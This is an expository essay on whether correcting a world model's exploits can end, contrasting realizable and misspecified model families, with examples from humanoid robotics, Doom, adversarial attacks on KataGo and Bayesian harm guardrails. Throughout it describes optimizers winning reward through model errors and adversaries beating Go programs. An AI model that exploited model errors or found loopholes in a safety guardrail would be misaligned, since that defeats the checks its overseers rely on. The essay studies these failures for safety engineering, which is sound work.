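# Whether patching a world model's exploits can end: realizability and misspecification

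## What is exploit patching, and what would it mean for it to end?

Exploit patching is the practice of correcting a world model after a search has found a plan that works only because the model is wrong. A world model is a mathematical or learned description that predicts what happens next, given a state and an action. Engineers use such models to test behaviour before trying it in reality. For example, a robot can rehearse a grasp thousands of times in a model without breaking anything. They pair the model with an optimizer, which searches for the plan or policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that scores best under the model. If the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for a plan, that plan can score very well and the optimizer may select it.

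Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, encountered this problem when training a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured movement on the real robot, fitted a world model to the recordings, and trained a policy inside the model by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). In one simulated run, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. Both behaviours are exploits, meaning that they score well in the model because the model is wrong, but do badly in reality.

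The same mistake also affects a verifier, a procedure that uses the world model to check whether a plan or policy meets a safety specification. A verifier need not produce a plan itself. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of evaluation as one of three main uses of world models, along with planning and learning from simulated experience. Suppose the specification for the G1 were that the box ends up in the hand and stays there. A verifier using the faulty model would approve a policy that never touches the box.

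Researchers have measured errors of this kind. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares world models' predictions for 240 robot action sequences with the outcomes in a physics simulator. A line fitted to the baseline predictions puts predicted success at about 9 per cent where true success is zero, because the generated videos show failed grasps as completed tasks. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which tests seven world models as evaluators of robot policies, describes a policy that looks ready for deployment but fails after a small change in the scene.

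### The patching loop

The usual response is to go back for more data. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as ordinary practice among control engineers, and Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, write out much the same cycle as an algorithm. In outline:

1. Collect data from the real system and fit the world model to them.
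2. Run the optimizer against the fitted model until it returns a policy with a high predicted score.
3. Run that policy in reality.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the policy did much worse than predicted, record what the real system did.
5. Add the record to the data, refit the model, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is the patch. Amigo and colleagues repeated the loop seven times on the G1, deploying the exploiting policies on the real robot to see what the box would do. Each round added 0.19 to 1.00 hours of data, for a total of 4.4 hours, and the team then refitted the model on the original recordings and all the data collected since. In the simulated runs they compare, the box stopped teleporting. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

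That is a good result for the robot, but it is weak evidence that patching had ended, because the ten attempts tested only one policy. The model may still have exploits that an eighth round of optimization would have found.

In accounts of hand-written simulators, patching has sometimes been followed by new exploits and sometimes by legitimate behavior. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which the hiding agents learned to run away forever across an endless floor. After the researchers added walls, the seekers learned to surf on top of boxes to get around the hiders' forts, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the wall of the play area. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Karl Sims's virtual creatures first cheated at swimming, but after patches to the simulator they evolved many ways of moving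 that broke no physical law. In both cases the patch changed the simulator's code or rules, and so changed which worlds the simulator could describe. A patch to a learned model of the G1 kind adds data without changing the model's design, which raises the question of whether data alone can ever eliminate the exploits.

The technical name for the underlying problem is "model exploitation", a phrase with no single origin. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces it to "model bias" and "compounding error", terms from the early 2010s with roots in control theory. Jeff Schneider had already written about exploitation in a related sense in 1996, and around 2018 researchers began to describe policies as exploiting regions where a learned model had little data. The phrase "model exploitation" came into common use after two papers.

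The earlier paper, Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When the model's predictions had little randomness, the trained agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the actual game, where an agent acting at random survived 210. Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions noisier, which raised survival in the actual game to 1,092 steps at the best setting. In the other paper, Janner and colleagues kept simulated runs short and started them from real states. Both remedies limit what the optimizer can gain from the model's errors without correcting them.

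### Families that contain the truth, and families that do not

A model family is the set of all models that a fitting procedure could return. For a neural network, the family contains the models given by every setting of the weights that training could reach. For a simulator with one unknown friction coefficient, it contains one model for each value of the coefficient.

A problem is realizable if the model family contains the true dynamics, and the family is misspecified if it does not. For example, the problem of a block sliding on a uniform table is realizable if the family has a model for every possible friction coefficient. If a strip of rubber is glued across the table, the same family is misspecified, because no single coefficient describes both surfaces.

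Membership requires a model that gives the right prediction for every state and action, including the right odds where the outcome is partly chance. It also depends on the choice of inputs. A network that receives only the current camera image makes the same prediction for a full box and an empty one that look alike, however large the network is. Whether a problem is realizable or misspecified doesn't determine whether a particular model is useful. A misspecified family may contain a model that is accurate enough for the job, and a model fitted to only five data points may predict badly even if the problem is realizable.

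### Where the errors come from

Estimation error comes from having too little data. The estimate of the block's friction is rough after a handful of noisy pushes and good after thousands. Modelling error is the error that even the best model in the family makes on the data in question. With the rubber strip in place, more pushes of the same kind only bring the estimate closer to the best compromise between the two surfaces. A single exploit is not enough to tell which error caused it. The box may have teleported because the data lacked recordings of near misses, or because the network cannot represent contact properly.

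A correct model can also give bad results because the optimizer stops at a mediocre plan or the program gets the arithmetic wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic fault in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. A simulated robot put a can into a basket and let go, and within one time step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out. PhysX had calculated an overlap of about two centimetres between objects that were not touching, because a fixed threshold in its distance calculation misclassified the small triangles of a thin basket wall. A smaller threshold removed the fault, and the robot policy under test then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. More data about cans would not have fixed the fault. It was not an exploit, because it worked against the policy, but an optimizer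 rewarded for throwing cans a long way could have exploited it.

Ross and Bagnell separate most of these errors in a single bound. Suppose the engineers observe m transitions of the real system, fit the model, and obtain a policy π from the optimizer. Then with high probability, for any rival policy π′,

J(π) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + C · H · [ε_mdl + ε_gen(m)].

J is the expected cost in reality, so lower is better. The term ε_oc is the amount by which the rival beats π inside the fitted model, and it is large when the search was poor. The term ε_mdl is the modelling error, the average gap between the true next-state probabilities and those of the best model in the family. The term ε_gen(m) is the estimation error. If the fitting procedure finds the best model in the long run, this error shrinks to zero as m grows, typically in proportion to 1/√m.

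Two factors, C and H, multiply the model's errors. C depends on coverage, which is how well the collected data include the states and actions that the two policies would visit. It can be enormous when π visits states and actions missing from the data. H grows with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the planner looks and equals 1/(1−γ) for discount factor γ. The term ε_mdl is zero in a realizable problem. In other problems it is generally positive, and it becomes the main limit on performance once data are plentiful. The bound has no term for arithmetic errors like those in PhysX.

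### Three senses of ending

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, give a recent example of patching that helped but did not end exploitation. Their planner learned to rely on grasps that miss a cube, because the world model predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. They collected the failures and refitted the world model. On a score that discounts the tasks a motionless robot passes, performance rose from 83.4 to 88.6 with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 with another. The false grasps became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling write that the question of when exploitation comes back "remains open".

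In the strictest sense, patching ends when no exploit is left. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a version of this precise by defining a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their true ranking. This definition covers more than the exploits an optimizer would actually return, since both policies may be poor. We call the absence of any such pair a strict ending.

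A weaker definition, ending up to a tolerance, requires only that no exploit above a stated size remain. The same paper defines ε-exploitability by requiring that one policy be better by more than ε in the model and the other be better by more than ε in reality. A pair of policies that differ by ε or less in the model therefore does not count, even if one of them is a disaster in reality. The loss in reality is what matters for safety, so the tolerance should be stated in terms of that loss.

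An on-policy ending requires only that the model's predictions become accurate on the states that its own policies visit. Ross and Bagnell designed their version of the loop with this goal in mind. They draw half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a separate exploration distribution, so the data include states that the policy visits after the latest refit.

An argument can succeed for one of these senses and fail for another. For example, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, for finite problems and any policy set in which the action probabilities can vary freely at least a little, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. The result excludes cases where every policy scores the same, but it nearly rules out a strict ending for an imperfect model. However, the paper also proves that an imperfect model has no ε-exploits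 when the planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so patching can still end in the sense that allows a tolerance.

An on-policy ending would require the model to be accurate only on the states its policy visits. The G1's model could be wrong about a corner of the room that the policy never enters, and the engineers would have no reason to care. But the error would matter for a verifier that checks plans from another source, because one of those plans may lead into the corner. Accuracy on visited states is also usually an average, which can hide a rare state with a very bad outcome.

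### The argument

The argument under examination is that if the model family contains the true dynamics, enough data of the right kind will identify them and patching will end. Otherwise, the argument goes, errors remain after every patch, and a strong enough optimizer will find them. It is a question of fact whether people can write down and fit a family that contains the true dynamics of the system someone wants to control or verify.

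The strength of the second conditional depends on what "ending" means. If patching ends only when no exploits remain, the conditional is easy to believe but of little use to an engineer, because an exploit worth a fraction of a cent would be enough to make it true. If exploits below some tolerance are allowed, the conditional becomes a claim about the size of the remaining errors, which misspecification alone does not determine. The first conditional depends on the words "of the right kind". If no recording ever includes a push across the far end of the table, the fitted model may be wrong there even if the family contains the truth.

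## If the true dynamics are in the model family, why does patching end?

In the simplest realizable problem, patching ends because each exploit rules out at least one wrong model and the family has a finite number of them. Suppose the family has K deterministic models, each predicting a single next state for every state and action, and one of them is the true dynamics. Engineers who know the starting state pick any model that agrees with all the data so far, and the optimizer returns a plan that scores well under it. They carry out the plan and record every step. If the plan does badly because the model is wrong, the real system must at some step have entered a state the model did not predict, so the engineers discard that model. They never discard the true model, because its predictions are always correct. After at most K−1 exploits, only the true model is left, and the optimizer has no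 errors to exploit.

Some problems reach this limit. One example is a safe with a three-digit code and a family of 1,000 models, each predicting that a different code opens the door. When the optimizer enters the code that works in the current model and the door stays shut, the engineers can rule out only that model, so they may need 999 patches. Usually one failure rules out more than one model. If each of the 1,000 models instead places a single hole under a different tile of a factory floor, a robot that falls in reveals where the hole is, which rules out all 999 wrong models at once.

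The argument doesn't depend on data coverage, because an exploit takes the real system to a place where the model is wrong and so produces the missing data. It also holds for an optimizer of any strength. A stronger optimizer may find the exploits sooner, but it can't find more than K−1 of them.

### When outcomes are partly chance

When the dynamics are noisy, a single bad result no longer refutes a model. If a model gives a robot a 5 per cent chance of slipping at each step, one slip is unlucky but consistent with the model. Evidence against the model has to build up over many steps.

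Under Bayes' rule, each model starts with a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data. Each observation then multiplies the odds of the true model over a rival by the probability the true model gave that observation, divided by the probability the rival gave it. The updated weights are called posterior weights. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for independent observations, the average amount added to the log odds is the relative entropy between the truth and the rival, which measures how badly the rival predicts data from the truth. Relative entropy is positive unless the two models make identical predictions, so the odds drift towards the true model.

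Suppose the robot really slips on 10 per cent of steps and the rival model puts the rate at 5 per cent. The relative entropy per step is

0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. To move from even odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, the log-odds must rise by ln(1,000), or about 6.91. Dividing by 0.0207 gives about 335 steps.

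This is an average. Each slip adds 0.69 to the log-odds in favour of the true dynamics, and each step without a slip subtracts 0.054, so a run with unusually few slips can favour the rival. In roughly one run in twenty, the rival is still ahead after 335 steps. If the true dynamics start at odds of a million to one against, they need only about 670 more steps to reach even odds.

The closer a rival is to the truth, the longer it takes to rule out. Reaching the same odds of 1,000 to 1 against a rival slip rate of 9 per cent takes about 11,700 steps. But that rival also causes smaller errors. The robot's true chance of taking ten steps without slipping is 35 per cent. The 9 per cent model predicts 39 per cent, and the 5 per cent model predicts 60 per cent. An engineer who tolerates small errors can therefore stop long before there is enough data to identify the true slip rate.

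Rejecting a rival model takes more observations when the danger is rare. Suppose the true accident rate is 1 in 1,000 and the rival predicts 1 in 2,000, again wrong by a factor of two. The engineers then need about 35,700 observations, which would include about 36 accidents. That many slips on a floor would be a nuisance, but if each accident kills someone, nobody can patch the model this way.

### The conditions for identification

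The prior must first give the true dynamics positive weight. Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero. If the true dynamics start at zero, the posterior either settles on a wrong model or doesn't settle.

The data must also distinguish the candidates. If a rival model makes the same predictions as the true one in every situation the engineers record, the relative entropy is zero and the odds don't change. Control engineers try to prevent this through persistent excitation, which means varying the inputs enough to exercise all of a system's behaviour. Ross and Bagnell explain that such methods eventually find the correct model, for instance by trying every action in every state of a finite system, but only assuming that the model is in the family.

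Bengio and colleagues describe two candidates that differ on whether a harm signal switches on whenever harm occurs or whenever the equipment records harm. As long as the equipment works, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights does not change. If the equipment fails, the data favour the second candidate, although the first correctly describes harm. More data of this kind would make a verifier more confident in the wrong definition. They suggest keeping both candidates in play and having the system avoid tampering with the equipment, which works if the first candidate counts tampering as a harm.

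The fitting method must be able to find the model that fits the data best. A computer can check every model in a list of 1,000. Training a neural network, however, is a local search through possible weights, and it may stop at weights that fit the data less well than others would. The fitted model could then remain wrong even if the family contained the true dynamics and there were enough data to identify them.

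Finally, the dynamics must not change. Suppose the robot slips on 5 per cent of its first 10,000 steps, while its wheels are new, and on 10 per cent after the tread wears down. The old data now count heavily against the correct rate, and the robot needs about 8,100 more steps before the 10 per cent model catches up with the 5 per cent model. The engineers could discard old data or add models in which the tread wears down. If the wear follows one of those models, the problem is realizable again.

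### Why exploits can end before the dynamics are known

An optimizer searches for plans that score well, so it tests errors that make a plan look better than it is. It avoids states that the model wrongly rates as bad, so patching corrects overestimates much faster than underestimates.

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a hospital ward as quickly as possible. Its model correctly predicts that the corridor takes 60 seconds, but it is wrong about the other three routes. It predicts 50 seconds for the lift, which actually jams, and 70 seconds for a ramp, which is actually blocked. It also predicts that a footbridge is closed, when the bridge is open and takes 40 seconds. On the first run the optimizer chooses the lift, the robot gets stuck, and the engineers patch the model. From then on the robot takes the corridor, and every trip goes as predicted.

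Patching has ended for this task, but two errors remain in the model. The error about the footbridge adds 20 seconds to each trip but causes no failure that would prompt anyone to correct it. The model also overrates the ramp, but the optimizer won't choose the ramp while the corridor is open. If the corridor closes for repairs, the robot will head for the ramp and the exploits will start again.

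Chance adds to the imbalance. A robot whose true slip rate is 10 per cent will slip at least three times in its first ten steps about 7 per cent of the time. If it then rates the floor as dangerous and avoids it, it collects no more data there, and its estimate of the slip rate stays too high. After a lucky start it would keep using the floor, and later slips would correct the estimate.

Ross and Bagnell point out the harmful half of this pattern. Where data are scarce, a model may badly underestimate the cost of some states, which encourages the policy to visit them. Their remedy, drawing half the data from a separate exploration distribution, also helps with the other half of the pattern, because a robot that sometimes explores will eventually cross the footbridge. Such exploration can be dangerous when the model's prediction of danger is correct.

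### Bounding harm before the truth is known

A verifier may not need to identify the true dynamics if it can put a reliable upper limit on the risk of the plan it is checking. Bengio and colleagues study a guardrail of this sort, which rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the right member foresees. The most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is never too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's.

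On a real committee, some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the method weights each theory by its posterior probability. The easier case is independent data, where each observation is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution. The family can be infinite, provided its members could in principle be listed one by one and make different predictions. If the truth has positive prior weight, its posterior weight converges to 1 with probability 1, so from some finite time on it has more weight than any other theory.

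Once the truth has the largest weight, the guardrail's estimate of harm is no lower than the true risk. Let w\* be the truth's weight and h\* the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, w × h, so w × h is at least w\* × h\*. Because the truth has the largest weight, w is at most w\*, so h must be at least h\*. The theorem gives no time after which this holds, and an engineer watching the weights could not be sure that the time had passed.

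Independence is also a poor assumption for the patching loop, because each policy depends on the data from earlier rounds. Without that assumption, Bengio and colleagues obtain a weaker result. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least 1−δ that the truth's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. For example, if the truth starts with a weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its weight never falls below 0.0005.

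The reason is that 1 divided by the weight on the true dynamics does not rise on average from one observation to the next, however the engineers choose what to observe. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit. The chance that such a price ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, buying the share and waiting for that rise would make money on average.

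This result doesn't guarantee that the true theory will end up with most of the posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which two theories disagree only about the first observation, which is a 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under the rival. Every later observation is a fair coin toss under both. If the first observation is a 1 and the true theory's prior weight was small, its posterior weight drops to about δ times its prior weight and stays there.

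They derive two harm bounds from the weaker result. The first is the largest product of a theory's weight and its predicted probability of harm, divided by δ times the truth's prior weight. With the numbers above, this division multiplies the product by 2,000. A theory with weight 0.9 that predicts a 0.1 per cent chance of harm would give an upper limit of 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

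For the second bound, the guardrail ranks the theories by weight and shortlists each theory that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory is always on the shortlist, so the highest estimate of harm on the shortlist is never below the true risk.

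This result is strong for exploit patching because it covers every action at every time, so an optimizer cannot defeat the guardrail by searching harder for unusual actions. It also applies before the data have identified the dynamics. However, the engineers must compute the posterior weights exactly, and to choose α they must know a lower bound on the prior weight of the true dynamics.

### What the guardrail costs

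Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an "exploding bandit". A bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards it doesn't know in advance. Theirs has ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each reward varies randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

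There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent starts by giving each the same weight. The family therefore contains the true list, and it is small enough for a computer to update every weight. The experiment also included a guardrail that used the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, and one that used the average prediction across all the candidates.

The shortlist guardrail's behaviour depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the shortlist was long and nearly always included a candidate that predicted an explosion, so the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. Up to a point the extra risk brought more reward, but at the loosest threshold, which allowed a 10 per cent chance of harm per action, the agent died so early that reward began to fall. Intermediate values of α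 gave results much like the averaging guardrail's, sometimes with less reward and more deaths.

The theory requires a small α, which makes the guardrail more cautious. For a 95 per cent guarantee with 1,024 equally weighted candidates, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Larger values can fail on dangerous actions. When an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50 per cent, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated it.

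Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at the 10 per cent threshold. These deaths didn't result from an exploit, because the guardrail's probabilities were correct. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk of an explosion lead to one about 93 per cent of the time. With a perfect world model, someone still has to choose a threshold low enough for the number of actions the system will take.

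The experiment is small, but it fairly represents the realizable case early on. When data are scarce, a verifier can avoid wrong approvals by approving very little. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

### Go, where the rules are exact

Go is a test case for perfectly known dynamics. Each move has exactly one result, and programmers can write the rules directly into a program, so the dynamics have neither estimation error nor modelling error. But no program can play out every continuation, so it also needs a way to judge who is winning. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, does this with a neural network trained mainly on games the program plays against itself. KataGo also searches ahead from the current position, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

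*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary, a program trained to beat one particular opponent, in this case the Go program KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo judges to be safe, then captures the ring. Amateurs can beat this adversary, yet it won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began patching against the attack by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions based on it. The patched versions defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether this defence and two others would hold against new attacks.

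For one of these defences, they ran their own patching loop. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, which played in 18 per cent of the training games, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they kept the training method much the same but replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might have been why KataGo misjudged large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

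All the attacks in this table are versions of the ring attack:

| Network under attack | Defence | Adversary's win rate | Network's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Hand-written ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training on such positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
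| KataGo after the nine-round loop | Repeated training against new adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | New design, ordinary self-play | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the networks used different amounts of search. But no defence listed withstood an adversary trained specifically against it.

The patches still helped. In the nine-round loop, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits. Attacks also became harder to extend to higher visit counts. One new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the final version, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might lead to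 a full defence. Their own loop built up attacks slowly because finding them took 18 times as much computing power as training against them.

One of the new attacks relied not on rings but on superko, a rule in most versions of Go that forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that sets up a shape in which KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search. The network misjudged the position even though it had trained under superko and receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids.

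These results don't contradict the elimination argument, because KataGo's errors don't come from its model of the rules. Ross and Bagnell's bound separates model error from planning error, although they wrote it for a single decision-maker, not a two-player game. With exact rules, the two terms for model error are zero. The remaining term, ε_oc, is the loss from failing to find the best plan within the model, and more data about the rules of Go would not reduce it.

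A player who could evaluate every position correctly wouldn't need to predict its opponent's moves, because in a winning position it would have a winning answer to any of them. So it wouldn't matter that the rules don't determine which move an opponent will choose, or that the adversary plays very unlike KataGo.

The reason the evaluations stay wrong is less certain. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may seldom explore the positions an adversary creates, which would be a failure of coverage. It is also possible that no network of this size can evaluate every Go position correctly, in which case the family of evaluations is misspecified even though the rules are exact. The transformer's defeats are evidence against convolution being the only cause, but Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do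 better.

Later work has reduced the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games from openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary succeeded 23.91 per cent of the time, compared with 70.44 per cent against a purely convolutional network. The researchers did not train a new adversary against their network, which is the test that the earlier defences failed.

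According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the former world champion Ke Jie claimed on a live stream in August that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately senseless moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The article names no current program and gives no game records, so this unconfirmed claim is weak evidence that the flaw persists.

The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that diagnoses errors in quantum computers. One round of adversarial training cut successful attacks at the network's weakest point by 96 per cent, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point and used it in most of its successful attacks.

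A verifier with an exactly correct world model could fail the way KataGo does if it relied on a learned estimate of where a plan leads. The Bayesian guardrail could fail the same way. Its guarantee assumes exact posterior weights, which a computer can calculate for 1,024 candidates but not for a detailed model of the world. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the weights, and they list as an open problem how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in that network's estimates.

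## If the true dynamics are outside the family, why do errors survive every patch?

The elimination argument works only if the family contains a model that no observation can refute. If the safe has a four-digit code and every model in the family predicts a three-digit one, 1,000 failed attempts rule out the whole family and leave the engineers with no world model.

Most fitting procedures avoid this outcome because they never discard anything. They return the member of the family that is closest to the data on average, however far off it is, and that average depends on where the engineers collected the data. Suppose the table with the rubber strip has a friction coefficient of 0.2 on the bare surface and 0.8 on the rubber. The family allows only one coefficient, and the fit is the average of the measured values. If one push in ten is on the strip, the fit is 0.26, and blocks on the rubber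 stop well short of where the model predicts. The engineers patch this by adding pushes on the strip until half the data come from there, which raises the fit to 0.5. This reduces the error on the rubber but increases it on the bare surface, where blocks now slide much further than predicted, perhaps off the edge.

In general, let ν be the distribution of states and actions in the data, T(s,a) the true distribution of next states, and T_θ(s,a) the distribution predicted by family member θ. With enough data, a maximum-likelihood fit normally approaches

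θ\*(ν) = the θ that minimizes the average, over ν, of D(T(s,a) ‖ T_θ(s,a)),

where D is relative entropy. Ross and Bagnell use this average as one of their measures of model error, and they point out that for linear models minimizing it amounts to linear regression. If the family contains the true dynamics, they score zero whatever ν is, so no change in the data can make another member fit better. If it doesn't, the best compromise generally changes with ν, and the patching loop changes ν in every round.

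### Fitting straight lines to a curve

In a small example, the world model predicts only the payoff of an action a between 0 and 1. The true payoff is 4a(1−a), which is 0 at both ends and peaks at 1 when a = 0.5. There is no noise. The family consists of all straight lines, and the engineers use least squares to choose the line with the smallest total squared error.

The engineers start with data at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the payoffs are 0, 0.36, 0.64 and 0.84. Each row of the table shows the fitted line, the action the optimizer picks, and the result, which the engineers then add to the data.

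| Data points | Fitted line | Action chosen | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 + 2.8a | 1 | 2.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.456 − 0.275a | 0 | 0.456 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.335 − 0.105a | 0 | 0.335 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.264 − 0.006a | 0 | 0.264 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.218 + 0.059a | 1 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.228 − 0.083a | 0 | 0.228 | 0 |

The first patch cuts the error at a = 1 from 2.84 to 0.18, but it raises the error at a = 0 from 0.04 to 0.456, and the optimizer moves to a = 0. After three patches there, the line slopes upward again and the optimizer returns to a = 1.

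This alternation never stops. The slope of the fitted line is positive exactly when the average of all the actions tried so far is below about 0.226, which is the payoff-weighted average action in the original data. Every patch at 1 raises the average and every patch at 0 lowers it, so the optimizer can't stay at either end forever. In the long run it chooses 0 about 3.4 times for each time it chooses 1, and it never tries 0.5.

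The overestimate does shrink. Every patch records a payoff of 0, so the payoffs in the data always add up to 1.84, and their average over n data points is 1.84/n. The fitted line passes through this average and becomes nearly flat. After 100 patches, the model predicts a payoff of only about 0.018 for the action the optimizer chooses. An engineer who compared predictions with results would see the gap closing and might reasonably conclude that patching had worked. It has worked by the on-policy standard, because the model's predictions are almost exactly right for the two actions its policies choose, even though those are the two worst actions available.

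The modelling error also nearly disappears, since a flat line at 0 fits data from the two ends perfectly. Ross and Bagnell's bound still allows the loss because its coverage factor, C, grows without limit when the rival policy plays 0.5 and the data never include it. A verifier using this late model would at least err on the safe side, because if the specification required a payoff of 0.5, it would reject every plan, including the one whose actual payoff is 1.

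An engineer reading the log would notice that action 0.3 once yielded 0.84 and could go back to it. This fallback is sensible in a problem with one decision and no noise, but it is less useful for a robot that rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

### Exploration and a larger family

Ross and Bagnell's exploration remedy makes the overestimate permanent in this example. Suppose half the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the average payoff is 2/3, and the other half come from the optimizer's choices, which pay 0. The average payoff in the data is 1/3. Whenever the fitted line is higher at one end, the optimizer chooses that end, and the new data lower the line there. The visits to the two ends even out, and the fit tends to a flat line at 1/3, although the ends pay 0.

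The optimizer still chooses one end of the range or the other and still receives 0, but the model now always predicts a payoff of about 1/3 for that choice. Exploration has made the model more accurate on average over the whole range but less accurate at the two actions the optimizer chooses. A verifier that checks for a predicted payoff of at least 0.3 would approve both.

More data can't solve the problem because no straight line ranks 0.5 above all other actions. A straight line is highest at one end unless it is flat, in which case every action ties. Not every misspecified family has this defect. A family of tent shapes, each rising in a straight line to a peak and then falling, also lacks the true curve, but a tent that peaks at 0.5 would lead the optimizer to the best action.

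Adding a squared term to the family removes the problem. The engineers now fit curves of the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂a², and the original four data points, none of them beyond 0.3, give exactly 4a − 4a². The optimizer picks 0.5, where the predicted and actual values are both 1, so no patches are needed. With noisy measurements, the first curve could be badly wrong at the far end, but that would be estimation error, which data from the optimizer's mistakes would correct.

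### Can weighting the data help?

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs in the data and the inputs on which a model must make predictions. One response is to weight some data points more than others. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out the best weights for large samples. If the family is misspecified, each point's weight should be the ratio of how common its input is in the target population to how common it is in the data. If the family contains the truth, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between these extremes.

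The location of the data affects how quickly the fit reaches the truth in a realizable problem, but in a misspecified one it affects which model the fit converges to. Engineers with a misspecified model therefore have to decide where they want it to be accurate.

Weighting suits a survey whose target population is fixed. In the patching loop, the target is the set of states and actions that the next policy will visit, which depends on the fit. After the first failure in the straight-line example, the engineers could give the new point at a = 1 overwhelming weight. The line would then pass through the true payoff there, but its prediction at a = 0 would rise to 0.484, slightly higher than the 0.456 from the unweighted fit. The optimizer would move away from a = 1, where the model had just become accurate. Weighting could not have prevented the first failure either, because there were no data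 near a = 1 to give more weight.

### Bayesian learning without the truth

A Bayesian learner keeps a weight on every member of the family instead of returning a single fit, but with independent data, its posterior usually concentrates on the members with the least relative entropy to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a version of this in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, under conditions on the size of the family and on how the prior spreads its weight.

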